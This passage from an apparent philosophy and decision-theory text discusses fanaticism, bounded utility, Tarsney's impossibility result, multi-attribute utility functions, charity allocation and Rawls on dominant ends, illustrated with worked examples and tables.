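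The following example uses a bell-like curve with a sharp peak (a Laplace distribution) to represent an agent's uncertainty about how much value exists elsewhere. Let b be the average distance between the true total and the agent's central estimate. We assume that the agent's own payoff is independent of this background. A gamble with a chance p of adding V lives then dominates adding s lives for certain exactly when

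p × (1 − e^(−V/b)) ≥ 1 − e^(−s/b).

The table compares three gambles with saving ten people for certain. "Required" means that the gamble dominates, and "optional" means that neither option does.

| Gamble | Expected lives | b = 10 | b = 1,000 | b = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 30 lives | 15 | optional | required | required |
| One-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 | 100 | optional | optional | required |
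| One-in-a-million chance of a trillion | 1,000,000 | optional | optional | optional |

With enough background uncertainty, the agent must make ordinary choices much as an expected value maximiser would. The last gamble has by far the highest expected value, but it remains optional in every column.

To see why, suppose b = 1,000,000 and consider a level of total value far below the agent's central estimate. If the world would otherwise fall short of that level, the chance that it would do so by ten lives or less is about one in 100,000. Saving ten people for certain makes up the shortfall in those cases. A gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of success can make up the shortfall at most one time in a million, however large the prize. Saving the ten therefore gives a better chance of reaching that level, so the gamble can't dominate it.

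Tarsney's general results show that, given enough background uncertainty, an option with higher expected value comes to dominate its rival, but this is harder when its advantage depends on smaller probabilities of more extreme payoffs. The agent may decline Pascal's mugging without treating any probability as zero. It may also accept, since the rule permits recklessness but doesn't require it.

The main objection is that the agent's freedom to choose depends on its ignorance of distant matters. In the example, the cut-off is roughly s/b, so it shrinks as uncertainty grows. If the agent's estimate of the total could easily be wrong by 10^22 lives, dominance requires it to fund Barrett's research, with its 10^−18 chance of success, instead of saving 1,000 people. If it learned the total exactly, the research would become optional again, whatever the total was. Wilkinson attacks this feature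 with his Indus Valley example. Tarsney admits that it seems implausible at first for background uncertainty to affect what an agent must do, but defends the conclusion. The rule also gives little guidance to an agent that cares only about its own garden and knows what is in it.

### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett wants a rule that forbids recklessness outright. He calls any theory that rejects recklessness *moderate*. He is most attracted to difference-making discounting, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. He tries to show that the usual objections to moderate theories either affect only some of them or raise equally serious problems for reckless theories.

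He answers the devil by making the threshold vague. In his view, a much larger payoff can make up for a slight fall in probability only while the new probability is still large enough to matter. There is no exact point at which a probability becomes negligible. Similarly, taking away one grain never seems to destroy a heap, but we can't conclude that a single grain is a heap. So although no single trade with the devil seems to be the mistake, the agent can still judge the last ticket worse than the first.

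This explains why it is so hard to say which trade to refuse, but it doesn't make refusing any more reasonable. However we make the threshold precise, at some trade the agent would reject a prize of any size because of a 0.1 per cent fall in probability. An agent facing the devil also has to stop trading at some point, and it can't work out where from its utility function, even if it knows that function completely, because the threshold is part of its rule for handling risk.

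Difference-making discounting also violates stochastic dominance, a flaw Barrett calls its "dirty secret". In his example, five states are equally likely, and the baseline contains a different number of happy lives in each. The agent can add one life for certain or add 1,000 lives in the first state only.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
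| Total with the sure life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total with the gamble | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both options give equal chances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lives. The remaining 20 per cent chance gives 5 lives with the sure option and 1,000 with the gamble. If the agent ignores any chance of 20 per cent or less of making a difference, it chooses the sure life, although the gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total. (An example with a realistic threshold would need many more states.) Barrett accepts this result because he thinks only the parts of the world that the agent can affect should influence its choice. He adds that reckless agents can't combine stochastic dominance with this idea either, for reasons like those in Russell's argument about separability.

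Agents that ignore small probabilities can also lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that two boxes, one safe and one risky, are both "winners". If they are winners, the safe box contains $1,000 and the risky box has an even chance of containing $1,000,000 or nothing. If they are not, the safe box contains $10 and the risky box contains $20.

An agent that ignores chances of 5 per cent or less values the risky box at $20, because it disregards both the 5 per cent chance of a million dollars and the 5 per cent chance of an empty box. It values the safe box at 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $10, or $109, so it pays extra to get it. Then it learns whether the boxes are winners. If they are, the risky box is equally likely to hold the million or nothing, so the agent values it at $500,000 and the safe box at $1,000. If they aren't, it values the risky box at $20 and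 the safe box at $10. Either way, the agent pays again to swap, although it could have had the risky box for free at the start.

Barrett replies that reckless agents do worse. An agent like Lin, whose St Petersburg ticket has just revealed a finite prize, would pay any finite amount to swap it for a fresh ticket. But this comparison favours moderation less than Barrett suggests, because the boxes involve only a handful of finite prizes, while Lin's loss requires infinitely many. Someone who treats infinite gambles as a special problem for everyone could reasonably worry more about the boxes. Barrett also acknowledges that agents with bounded utility can avoid both kinds of loss, so his argument can't show that ignoring small probabilities is better than bounding utility.

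### Tarsney's impossibility result

Difference-making discounting has the agent focus on the difference it makes. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, thinks the agent should care about how well things actually turn out. Seen that way, real choices rarely involve an almost impossible outcome. A voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning without her, and her vote raises that chance very slightly. If she watches television for an hour instead, she improves her life a little whoever wins. The choice between donating to reduce the risk of human extinction and donating to help poor people directly is similar.

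To avoid long shots in these cases too, an agent needs a more general preference. For some improvement and some small probability, it must always prefer making that improvement to every outcome over moving that much probability, or less, from one outcome to a better one. This must hold however much better the second outcome is and however likely it already was. Tarsney calls the claim that rationality requires such a preference *General Positive Anti-Fanaticism*, and proves that this claim is incompatible with three principles.

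- *Acyclicity*: if an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and so on down a list, it doesn't prefer A to the last item.
- *Minimal Dominance*: if one outcome is better than another, the agent prefers getting the better one for certain to getting the worse one for certain.
- *No Best Outcome*: for every outcome, there is a better one.

No Best Outcome can be true even if value is bounded. It would be true if each extra year of happy life added less value than the one before, as long as it added something. A parallel proof for bad outcomes uses the principle that every outcome could be worse.

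The proof is easiest to follow with an unrealistically large probability. Suppose the agent would always rather improve every outcome by one unit than move a probability of 1/4 to any better outcome. There are four equally likely states, and each number is the units of good in that state.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P₁ | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
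| P₂ | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| P₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| P₄ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

P₀ and P₁ both improve on a starting point with 0 units in the first state and 5 in the others. P₁ adds one unit in every state, while P₀ raises the first state from 0 to 5. The agent always prefers the general improvement, so it prefers P₁ to P₀. Each later step has the same form, so it also prefers P₂ to P₁, P₃ to P₂ and P₄ to P₃. But P₀ guarantees 5 units and P₄ guarantees only 4, so by Minimal Dominance it prefers P₀ to P₄. These preferences form a cycle, which violates Acyclicity.

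The same argument works for any probability above zero if we use enough states. For a probability of one in a million, a million equally likely states and a million steps are enough. Tarsney doesn't entirely dismiss giving up Acyclicity, since the circle can be so long that nobody could exploit it in practice. An agent that ignores only differences in probability smaller than 10^−15 can avoid any circle of fewer than 10^15 steps. Still, he considers giving up Acyclicity a very serious drawback, and he finds the other two principles even harder to deny.

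### Why bounded utility is not enough

Utility doesn't appear in the proof, so the proof also applies to agents with bounded utility. If such an agent always assigns higher utility to a better outcome, it satisfies Acyclicity and Minimal Dominance. If there is also no best outcome, it must sometimes choose a tiny shift in probability over a sure improvement, however large the improvement and however small the shift.

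Consider again the agent with u(x) = x/(x+100). The world will contain a trillion happy lives unless a one-in-a-trillion catastrophe leaves it with none. The agent can either remove this risk or add 10,000 happy lives whether or not the catastrophe happens. If there is no catastrophe, the extra lives add only about 10^−18 to the agent's utility, because a trillion lives already bring its utility so close to the limit. If the catastrophe happens, they add 0.9901. The expected gain from adding lives is therefore about 0.9901 × 10^−12. The expected gain from removing the risk is almost exactly 1 × 10^−12, so the agent removes it.

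Removing the risk is worth one expected life, and the alternative is worth 10,000. An agent with u(x) = x would therefore take the 10,000 lives, while the agent with bounded utility pursues the long shot. If nothing else existed, the bounded agent would refuse to stake 10,000 sure lives on a one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize. Its bound prevents recklessness in that simple choice but encourages it when a very good outcome is already likely.

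An agent could avoid recklessness by giving the same utility to all outcomes above some threshold, for example all those at least as good as a trillion people living long, happy lives. This violates Minimal Dominance, because the agent would be indifferent between a trillion such lives and two trillion. Tarsney doesn't find the view at all plausible.

He also describes a discounting rule that satisfies General Anti-Fanaticism in full. The agent arranges each prospect's outcomes from worst to best and compares the two prospects percentile by percentile. If one is better over only a small enough range of percentiles, the agent ignores that advantage, however large it is. But an agent with a threshold of 1/4 would accept every step from P₀ to P₄, so its preferences would be cyclic.

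The theorem doesn't show that a rational agent must be reckless. An agent with complete and transitive preferences must prefer the shift in probability at some step of the sequence, but if its utility is bounded, it can do this and still refuse to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one. Tarsney prefers to give up completeness, which in practice lets an agent avoid long shots for as long as it can do so consistently. An agent might at first prefer P₀ to P₄, have no other preferences among the five prospects, and treat each choice as a commitment. It could then trade P₀ for P₁, P₁ for P₂ and P₂ for P₃, but it would refuse to trade P₃ for P₄, because its earlier choices commit it to ranking P₃ at least as high as P₀.

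### Making exceptions for extreme cases

An agent could also maximise expected value in ordinary cases and make an exception when the odds are extremely long. Barrett compares expected value theory to classical mechanics, which works well for objects of moderate size and speed but fails at the extremes. We don't abandon a useful theory just because it has a limited range. But physicists have other theories for very fast and very small objects, which agree with classical mechanics about ordinary ones. Decision theorists have no comparable theory of extreme gambles.

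An agent that makes an exception must still be consistent, because Tarsney's proof applies to its preferences however it arrived at them. If the exception applies only when the enormous payoff would otherwise be nearly impossible, the agent can refuse Pascal's mugger, but it will still fund the research when the same payoff has a 1 per cent chance of happening anyway. If the exception covers every tiny shift in probability, the agent's preferences become cyclic. The narrower exception is therefore a defensible response to the mugger, but it doesn't help someone who objects to long shots in general.

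Ignoring small risks also causes a problem when the risks are repeated. An agent that ignores a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster on each of 10,000 independent occasions has a 63 per cent chance of suffering at least one disaster. It could avoid this by assessing all the occasions together, but then it would need to know in advance which of its choices belong to the same series.

The agent must also decide which goods the exception covers. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends a form of fanaticism limited to rescue cases and argues that it is compatible with some ways of discounting small probabilities and some forms of risk aversion. If he is right, an agent might be allowed to refuse the mugger's offer of extra happy days but still be required to give up a sure rescue for a tiny chance of saving enough people.

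## Can one utility function contain many values?

Most of the gambles so far have involved one kind of good, such as years of life or lives saved, but a utility function can cover many kinds at once. It gives a single number to each outcome as a whole, and an outcome includes everything the agent cares about. A house buyer does something similar when she decides the most she would pay for each house on the market. Each price is a single amount of money, but it can reflect how much she cares about other things, such as the light, the garden and the walk to work.

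So an agent can have many values and still maximise expected utility. But having many values doesn't by itself protect it from fanaticism. Depending on how its utility function combines them, the agent may devote everything to one value, or risk losing them all for a tiny chance of vastly more of one.

### Utility over several attributes

Decision analysts call the separate things an agent cares about *attributes*. Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* sets out the main results of Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook on building utility functions over several attributes. In principle, the agent could compare every combination of attributes with a lottery between the best and worst combinations, as the traveller did with Bangkok. But five attributes with ten levels each make 100,000 combinations, so Keeney and Raiffa looked for conditions under which an agent can assess each attribute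 separately and then combine the results.

The basic condition is *utility independence*, which Keeney (1971), in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, introduced. Knowledge is utility independent of friendship if the agent's preferences between gambles over knowledge stay the same however much friendship it has. For example, if it would swap an even chance of 0 or 100 units of knowledge for 40 sure units when it has no friends, it would make the same swap when it has many. If friendship is also utility independent of knowledge, the utility function must have the form

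u = aK + bF + cKF.

Here K is the agent's utility for knowledge alone and F is its utility for friendship alone. Each is set to 0 at some low level of that good and 1 at some higher level. The weights a and b are positive, and a + b + c = 1.

If c isn't zero, this is the *multiplicative* form, because setting k = c/(ab) lets us rewrite it as the product 1 + ku = (1 + kaK)(1 + kbF). If c is zero, only the weighted sum aK + bF remains, which is the *additive* form. The additive form needs a stronger condition, *additive independence*, and Panchal gives a test for it using two lotteries on a fair coin.

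| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | much knowledge, much friendship | little of either |
| Second lottery | much knowledge, little friendship | little knowledge, much friendship |

Each lottery gives an even chance of much knowledge and an even chance of much friendship, and they differ only in how they pair the levels of the two goods. An agent with additive utility must be indifferent between them, whatever the levels. An agent that wants to be sure of at least one good thing prefers the second lottery, so it treats the two goods as substitutes and c is negative. An agent that thinks knowledge is worth more with friends to share it prefers the first, so it treats them as complements and c is positive.

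The conditions remain manageable as the number of attributes grows. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney 1974) shows that, for n attributes, n assumptions are enough to imply that the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. Each assumption concerns either trade-offs between two attributes or gambles over one.

A utility function doesn't have to take either form. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that adding pleasure to a life, and changing nothing else, may not improve it because the pleasure would be out of proportion. An additive function with a positive weight on pleasure can't represent this judgement, but a function over whole outcomes can do so by giving the lopsided life a lower number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz treat balance as another dimension of value, which in Keeney and Raiffa's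 terms means adding an attribute.

### Dividing a hundred hours

Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between knowledge and friendship, and each hour produces one unit of whichever it chooses. Its utility function adds the two values, weighting knowledge at 0.51 and friendship at 0.49. The table compares a linear function, 0.51k + 0.49f, with a square-root function, 0.51√k + 0.49√f, where k and f are the hours spent on each.

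| Hours on knowledge | Hours on friendship | Linear utility | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 51.00 | 5.10 |
| 75 | 25 | 50.50 | 6.87 |
| 52 | 48 | 50.04 | 7.07 |
| 25 | 75 | 49.50 | 6.79 |
| 0 | 100 | 49.00 | 4.90 |

Under the linear function, moving an hour from friendship to knowledge always adds 0.02 to utility, so the agent spends all 100 hours on knowledge, even though it values friendship almost as much. If we swapped the two weights, it would spend all 100 hours on friendship.

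Under the square-root function, the agent splits its time almost evenly because each good has diminishing returns. If it had spent 99 hours on knowledge, the hundredth would add only about 0.026 to its utility, while a first hour of friendship would add 0.49. The agent shifts time to friendship until a little more of either would add the same utility. This happens when k/f = (0.51/0.49)², or about 1.08, which gives 52 hours to knowledge and 48 to friendship. Swapping the weights would now shift only four hours from knowledge to friendship.

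Diminishing returns don't guarantee a balanced division. With square roots, every good with a positive weight gets some time, because the first moments spent on it are so valuable. Even with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, friendship would get about an hour. If each good instead has the utility x/(x+100), the weights of 0.51 and 0.49 again give a nearly even split, of about 51.5 and 48.5 hours. But if the weight on knowledge is at least four times the weight on friendship, knowledge gets all 100 hours, because even the hundredth hour of knowledge is worth at least as much as the first hour of friendship.

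An agent can also reach a balanced division without diminishing returns if it treats the goods as complements. In the multiplicative form with a = 0.41, b = 0.39 and c = 0.2, if K and F rise linearly from 0 at no hours to 1 at 100, the agent spends 55 hours on knowledge and 45 on friendship, because each makes the other more valuable. A commenter on the online essay *On charities and linear utility* uses complementarity to explain complex values, saying that people may prefer a unit of food and a unit of sex to two units of either without needing two kinds of utility.

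### One charity or several

The square-root agent splits its hours because it starts with none of either good. A person giving to charity is in a different position. In *Giving your all*, a Slate column, Landsburg (1997) argues that donors who care about the people they help should give all their donations to the cause they think most worthy, as long as their gifts are small compared with the cause.

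Suppose a donor values two charities by the same square-root function, with X and Y now measured in dollars instead of hours, and each charity already has $10 million. Her first dollar does about 4 per cent more good at the first charity, because 0.51 is about 4 per cent more than 0.49. Each $100 she gives there lowers the value of the next dollar by only about five parts in a million, so the first charity remains the better choice until it has about $10,833,000. If she has less than $833,000, she should therefore give it all to the first charity, although she would divide the money 52 to 48 if she were funding both from nothing.

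*The one charity theorem* generalises this argument informally. If utility changes smoothly with the charities' performance, and their performance changes smoothly with their income, then giving to one charity is optimal when the sum is small enough. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a small donor chooses much as a linear agent would. Similarly, in the examples about distant galaxies, goods that exist elsewhere made an agent with bounded utility behave almost as if its utility were linear.

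Landsburg supports the mathematics with a thought experiment. A donor plans to give first to CARE, an aid agency, and then to the American Cancer Society. If she learned that a stranger was also giving to CARE, she would still give to CARE first. But her own first gift helps CARE no more than the stranger's does, so after making it she has no more reason to switch to the Cancer Society. Landsburg suspects that people who divide their gifts often do so to feel good about giving.

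*On charities and linear utility* challenges the condition that a gift be small compared with a charity's budget. The relevant factors are how fast the charity's effectiveness falls as it receives the gift, and whether money for one charity makes another more effective. A large charity might need only $50 to finish a project and have little use for more. Someone with $100 should give it $50 and send the rest elsewhere. Such cases are probably rare for individual donors, who seldom know that a charity is $50 short.

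Attitudes to risk might also justify dividing a gift. Buchak (2023) argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that a donor who gives extra weight to bad results, or who dislikes unknown probabilities, can have good reason to support several organisations. Suppose each of two charities has a 1/2 chance, independently of the other, of turning every $100 into 100 units of good, and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected good from a $200 gift is 100 units however the donor divides it. Under Buchak's risk-weighted theory with r(p) = p², giving it all to one charity is worth 0.25 × 200, or 50. Splitting it equally gives a 3/4 chance of at least 100 units and a 1/4 chance of 200, which is worth 0.5625 × 100 + 0.0625 × 100, or 62.5.

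This calculation counts only the good the donor does herself. If she cares about the total good in the world, and is already very uncertain about that total, her $200 will hardly affect how risky the total is. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects risk aversion altogether in choices that affect other people's welfare, and thinks the most persuasive reasons for splitting gifts apply to large grantmakers rather than typical individuals.

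A donor who follows Landsburg's advice gives to only one charity without being devoted to a single cause. If her favourite charity received enough from other people, she would switch. So we can't infer from someone's giving to only one charity that she has only one value, or that she would neglect every other cause if she had more money to give.

### Balance and recklessness

The square-root agent divides its time sensibly between knowledge and friendship, but it would also stake everything on a one-in-a-million chance if the prize were large enough. Suppose it can have either 100 units of knowledge for certain or a one-in-a-million chance of y units, with its friendships unaffected. The weight of 0.51 applies to both options, so it cancels. The sure option is worth √100, or 10, and the gamble is worth √y/1,000,000, so the agent gambles whenever y is greater than 10^14. It would even give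 up both its 52 units of knowledge and its 48 of friendship for a one-in-a-million chance of 2 × 10^14 units of knowledge and nothing else.

A linear agent with a cap has the opposite combination. Suppose its utility is 0.51k + 0.49f up to a limit of 1,000. With 100 hours it can't get near the limit, so it gives them all to knowledge. But it won't trade 100 sure units of knowledge, which have a utility of 51, for a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, because that chance has an expected utility of at most 0.001. The table adds the two remaining combinations.

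| Utility function | Hours on knowledge and friendship | Single-minded with 100 hours? | Reckless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51k + 0.49f | 100 and 0 | yes | yes |
| 0.51k + 0.49f, capped at 1,000 | 100 and 0 | yes | no |
| 0.51√k + 0.49√f | 52 and 48 | no | yes |
| 0.51k/(k+100) + 0.49f/(f+100) | 51.5 and 48.5 | no | no |

All four combinations are possible because balance and recklessness depend on different features of the utility function. When the agent knows what each hour will produce, how it divides its time depends only on how it ranks sure outcomes. Recklessness depends on the size of the differences in utility between those outcomes. As in the example of the walker with the umbrella, two utility functions can give the same ranking of sure outcomes but different rankings of gambles.

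We can therefore change one trait without changing the other. Let s be the total utility under any of the functions in the table, and replace it with s/(s+100). A higher s still gives a higher result, so the agent divides its hours exactly as before. But utility can no longer exceed 1, so the agent isn't reckless. This also avoids a defect of the cap, which makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes at or above the limit. However, the two goods are no longer additively independent. When the agent has a great deal of friendship, its total utility is near the limit, so extra knowledge adds less than it would if the agent had little friendship, which makes the two goods substitutes.

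The linear agents in the table are also less devoted to knowledge than their timetables suggest. If an hour produced 1.05 units of friendship instead of 1, they would spend all 100 hours on friendship. An agent whose utility function included only knowledge would not switch for any amount of friendship.

### One unbounded term is enough

Adding more values doesn't prevent recklessness if even one of them has unbounded utility. Suppose an agent cares about ten things. Nine of them, including friendship, health and music, each have utility x/(x+100) and weight 0.11. The tenth, knowledge, has utility √x and weight 0.01.

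Even unlimited amounts of the first nine goods would give this agent a total utility of at most 9 × 0.11, or 0.99. A one-in-a-million chance of 10^16 units of knowledge has an expected utility of 0.01 × 10^8 × 10^−6, or 1. So the agent would give up any quantity of all nine other goods for that chance. The low weight on knowledge means the prize has to be larger, but a large enough prize will still persuade the agent.

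The same argument works for any sum with an unbounded term and any probability p above zero. Let U be the utility of what the agent has for certain, and B the utility if the gamble fails. The agent gambles if the prize's utility is greater than [U − (1 − p)B]/p. This threshold is finite, so a prize with enough of the unbounded good will exceed it. By the same reasoning, one term with no lower limit makes the agent negatively reckless, whatever its other values.

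The multiplicative form doesn't prevent recklessness either. If extra knowledge keeps raising the agent's utility without limit at some fixed level of friendship, then a large enough amount of knowledge at that level will make a gamble worth taking, however small the chance of winning. If knowledge were worthless to someone without friends, the prize would only have to include some friendship too. To avoid recklessness, the agent must bound either every term or the total.

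An unbounded term can also make an agent favor one value far more as its resources grow. With 100 hours, the agent with ten values spends about 28 on knowledge and 8 on each of the others. With a million hours, it spends about 988,000 on knowledge and about 1,400 on each of the others. Its utility function is the same in both cases, but with a million hours the nine bounded goods get close to their limits, so nearly all further time goes to the one good that can still add much utility.

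### Strict priority

So far, every value could be traded off against every other, even if the rate changed with the amounts. Some rankings don't allow such trade-offs. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) describes *trumping*, where any instance of one value is at least as good as any instance of another. In her example, which goes back to Laurence Tribe, no amount of eating chocolate could outrank the use of one's limbs, even of a little finger. Extreme forms of deontology, the view that morality consists of duties, hold that the duty not to lie or steal trumps any benefit from doing so.

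An agent with a *strict priority ranking* applies this idea to prospects. It always prefers the prospect with the better chance of the higher good, and considers the lower good only to break ties. Maggie ranks the aquarium and the park this way in Russell and Isaacs's example. No function that assigns one real number to each prospect can represent such preferences, whether or not those numbers are expected utilities.

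1. For each probability p between 0 and 1, consider two prospects. Both give a chance p of the higher good, and one also gives the lower good for certain.
2. The agent prefers the one with the lower good, so it must have the higher number. The two numbers therefore have a gap between them.
3. If q is greater than p, the agent prefers even the worse prospect at q to the better one at p. So the gap for q lies entirely above the gap for p, and no two gaps overlap.
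4. Every gap between two real numbers contains a fraction, so each probability would need a fraction of its own.
5. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. So no such function exists.

As with Maggie, a pair of numbers can still represent the agent's ranking, but the ranking violates continuity. The agent will give up any amount of the lower value for even the slightest chance of the higher one.

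An agent that ranks one value strictly above another will usually act as if it had only the higher one, because real options almost never give the higher value exactly equal chances. For example, a father who gave strict priority to his daughter's survival could never drive her to a birthday party. The drive would slightly increase her risk of death, and the party would count only as a tie-breaker.

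Most people who say that no amount of chocolate is worth a finger probably don't mean anything so extreme. A bounded utility function can capture what they mean. Suppose keeping the finger is worth a million units of utility, and x bars of chocolate are worth x/(x+100). No amount of chocolate can make up for the certain loss of the finger, since all the chocolate in the world is worth less than one unit. But 100 bars are worth half a unit, so the agent would accept a risk of less than one in two million of losing the finger to get them. This agent satisfies continuity and can accept the small risk of a trip to the shop.

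James Griffin prefers a weaker idea than trumping, on which enough of a higher value, but not just any amount, outranks any amount of a lower one. A monist can try to explain such judgements by diminishing returns, as when people tire of doughnuts and each extra one adds less value. Griffin replies that he might rank a certain amount of one thing above any amount of another even if each addition of the second kept its full value. A utility function that summarises preferences can level off as the second thing increases without implying that the additions become less valuable. But if the function measures value, each equally valuable addition must raise it by the same amount, so enough of the second thing will outweigh any fixed amount of the first.

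### Does a common scale misdescribe the values?

Some philosophers object to putting different values on one scale. *Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values which do not reduce to one, and *monism* is the view that there is only one. Tucker distinguishes weak from strong pluralism in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*. Weak pluralists hold that several properties make things good, such as being pleasant or being beautiful, but that goodness itself is a single thing. G. E. Moore held a view of this kind and compared goods by how much goodness they had. Strong pluralists, such as Michael Stocker and Martha Nussbaum, believe in several kinds of goodness that cannot be analysed in terms of one another. Many of them conclude that these kinds can no more be measured on a common scale than heat and intelligence can.

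The strong pluralists' best evidence comes from correct choices that people still regret. Chang imagines someone offered a thrilling job in a city far from her friends. She will lose something whichever option she takes, and what she gains won't make up for it. Stocker and Bernard Williams argue that monism can't explain this. If exciting work and friendship were both amounts of one thing, choosing the larger amount would leave nothing to regret, just as nobody regrets taking twenty dollars instead of ten.

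Thomas Hurka answers on behalf of monism. Suppose someone can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another. She should choose the ten, but can still reasonably regret that the first person got nothing. The *Value Pluralism* entry objects that this explains why a sensible person feels regret, but not why she might feel that something morally important has been lost. A monist who counts only the total amount of pleasure has to see the result as a pure gain.

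A defender of utility functions doesn't need to settle this dispute, because things can be measured on one scale without sharing one underlying value. When the traveller gave Bangkok a utility of 3/4, she only reported which lottery she would accept in its place, not that it contained three quarters of whatever makes Cardiff good. Griffin makes a similar point about well-being, that we can rank goods on a single scale even if there is no single value they all share. Williams, though a pluralist, calls it a baseless assumption that we can weigh two considerations only in terms of a third. For example, people weigh a building's beauty against its cost without believing that both are forms of something else.

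This reply is strongest when utility summarises preferences. The person with the job offer can have a utility function that ranks the job above staying and still feel regret. The function doesn't record her regret, just as the two travellers' identical numbers didn't record how thrilled each was about Cardiff. If she wants her losses to affect her choices, she can include them in her description of the outcomes, as Bonnie did with her broken promise.

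The reply is weaker when utility is supposed to measure how good outcomes are. Griffin calls his scale "worth to one's life", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may just be a single supreme value under another name. Someone who claims that an hour of friendship is exactly 0.49/0.51 as good as an hour of knowledge is asserting a common unit of goodness, which strong pluralists deny. Chang points out that they can still compare options, because one option can be better than another even if no number expresses how much better.

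The number of basic values also doesn't determine how single-minded an agent is. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good, may divide an evening between eating doughnuts and listening to Johnny Cash because the tenth doughnut gives less pleasure than the first. A pluralist with linear utility for knowledge and friendship will spend all 100 hours on knowledge.

Even on the summary reading, a complete utility function commits the agent to exact rates of exchange in its choices. Elizabeth Anderson thinks this distorts some kinds of value. Parents who love their children don't see them as parts of a total in which one child could be traded for another. In her view, parents can choose rationally by giving each child its due, without ranking the children's worth. If she is right, an agent may have good reasons to leave some pairs of options unranked, and its preferences would then violate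 completeness.

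## Is it irrational to put one goal above everything else?

A utility function can contain many values, but the four axioms don't require more than one. The chess player who neglects his job, marriage and health might have a utility function equal to his rating. He would then be indifferent between any two outcomes with the same rating, even if he is divorced in one and happily married in the other. He would still satisfy all four axioms, because he would rank every prospect by his expected rating. Since his preferences are consistent, anyone who thinks he is irrational has to object to what he wants.

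### Does reason judge ends?

On Hume's view, putting one goal above everything else isn't irrational. The chess player can use reason to choose which openings to study and to correct his false belief that whisky improves his endgame, but reason alone can't show that he should care about his marriage. Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, describes a modern version of this view, which he finds in Yudkowsky's writing about AI. On this version, an agent can correct its false beliefs when its predictions fail, but nothing similar corrects its utility function. When it reflects on its values, it has only its starting point and the demand for coherence to guide it. Carlsmith points out that this would be as true of humans as of machines.

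Other philosophers think a goal can itself be irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain he will suffer on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He knows what both would feel like and his preferences are consistent, yet many people find him irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony.

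If they are right, coherence isn't enough for rationality. But this doesn't settle the case of the chess player, who draws no such arbitrary line. Chess is worth caring about, and he seems wrong only to care about nothing else. A philosopher who thinks ends can be rational or irrational might even conclude that only one is rational. Henry Sidgwick thought that pleasure must be the single end that guides rational deliberation. To call the chess player irrational, we must also claim that several ends are rational.

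### Rawls on dominant ends

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) discusses people who subordinate all their aims to one, which he calls a *dominant end*. He contrasts this with an *inclusive end*, such as carrying out a plan of life, which orders several aims without making them all serve one of them.

Rawls can see why a dominant end is attractive. Someone choosing between holidays in Paris and Rome may find that she mainly wants to study certain styles of art, and that one city is better for all of them. But if she wants to see both the most famous church in Christendom, in Rome, and the most famous museum, in Paris, further analysis may not help her choose. With a dominant end, she would never be stuck, because every choice would be about how best to achieve that end.

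Rawls's main example is Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who took the dominant end to be serving God and so saving one's soul. Loyola held that we should prefer health to sickness, or a long life to a short one, only so far as it serves this end. A life devoted to one end need not look extreme. Thomas Aquinas, who also believed in a single final end, allowed play and amusement because they rest the mind for more important things. The chess player might likewise go for walks and see his friends if his game suffered when he didn't.

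Rawls concedes that subordinating every aim to one end breaks no principle of rational choice, or at least none of his "counting principles". One of these favours a plan that would achieve everything another plan would and something more. But he says that subordinating every aim to one "still strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad". He thinks that human good is varied because people's aims are varied, and that someone who makes all of his aims serve one disfigures himself to make them systematic.

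The axioms are slightly more demanding than Rawls's principles. Loyola's follower can satisfy continuity if he values health only as a means, because he then has one basic value. But if he also cares about health for its own sake, only enough to break ties, he has a strict priority ranking, which violates continuity. So by the standard of the axioms, complete devotion to one goal is more coherent than devotion that lets other values break ties.

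Rawls also observes that a vague end can hide how extreme a view is. "Serving God" can mean many things, and a believer who thinks God wants justice, mercy and care for one's family has to balance these as other people do. When the end is clear and specific, such as political power or wealth, Rawls thinks the fanaticism and inhumanity are obvious.

An agent doesn't become more fanatical by specifying its utility function completely, because the specification only describes what the agent already wants. A politician who writes down that he wants only power already had that single goal, and a believer who writes down how much justice he would give up for how much mercy still has several values.

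Rawls also treats a utility function as a record of preferences, so an agent can have one without having a dominant end. Hedonists do propose a dominant end, pleasure, which looks less fanatical than power because people take pleasure in so many things. Rawls still rejects it, because he thinks putting one quality of feeling above everything else is as unbalanced as putting wealth above everything else.

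### Irrational, or only a bad life?

Most of Rawls's criticisms concern value. He calls the pursuit of a single personal or social objective "inhuman" and contrary to our considered judgments of value. Someone could accept this and think the chess player has a bad life but is still perfectly rational.

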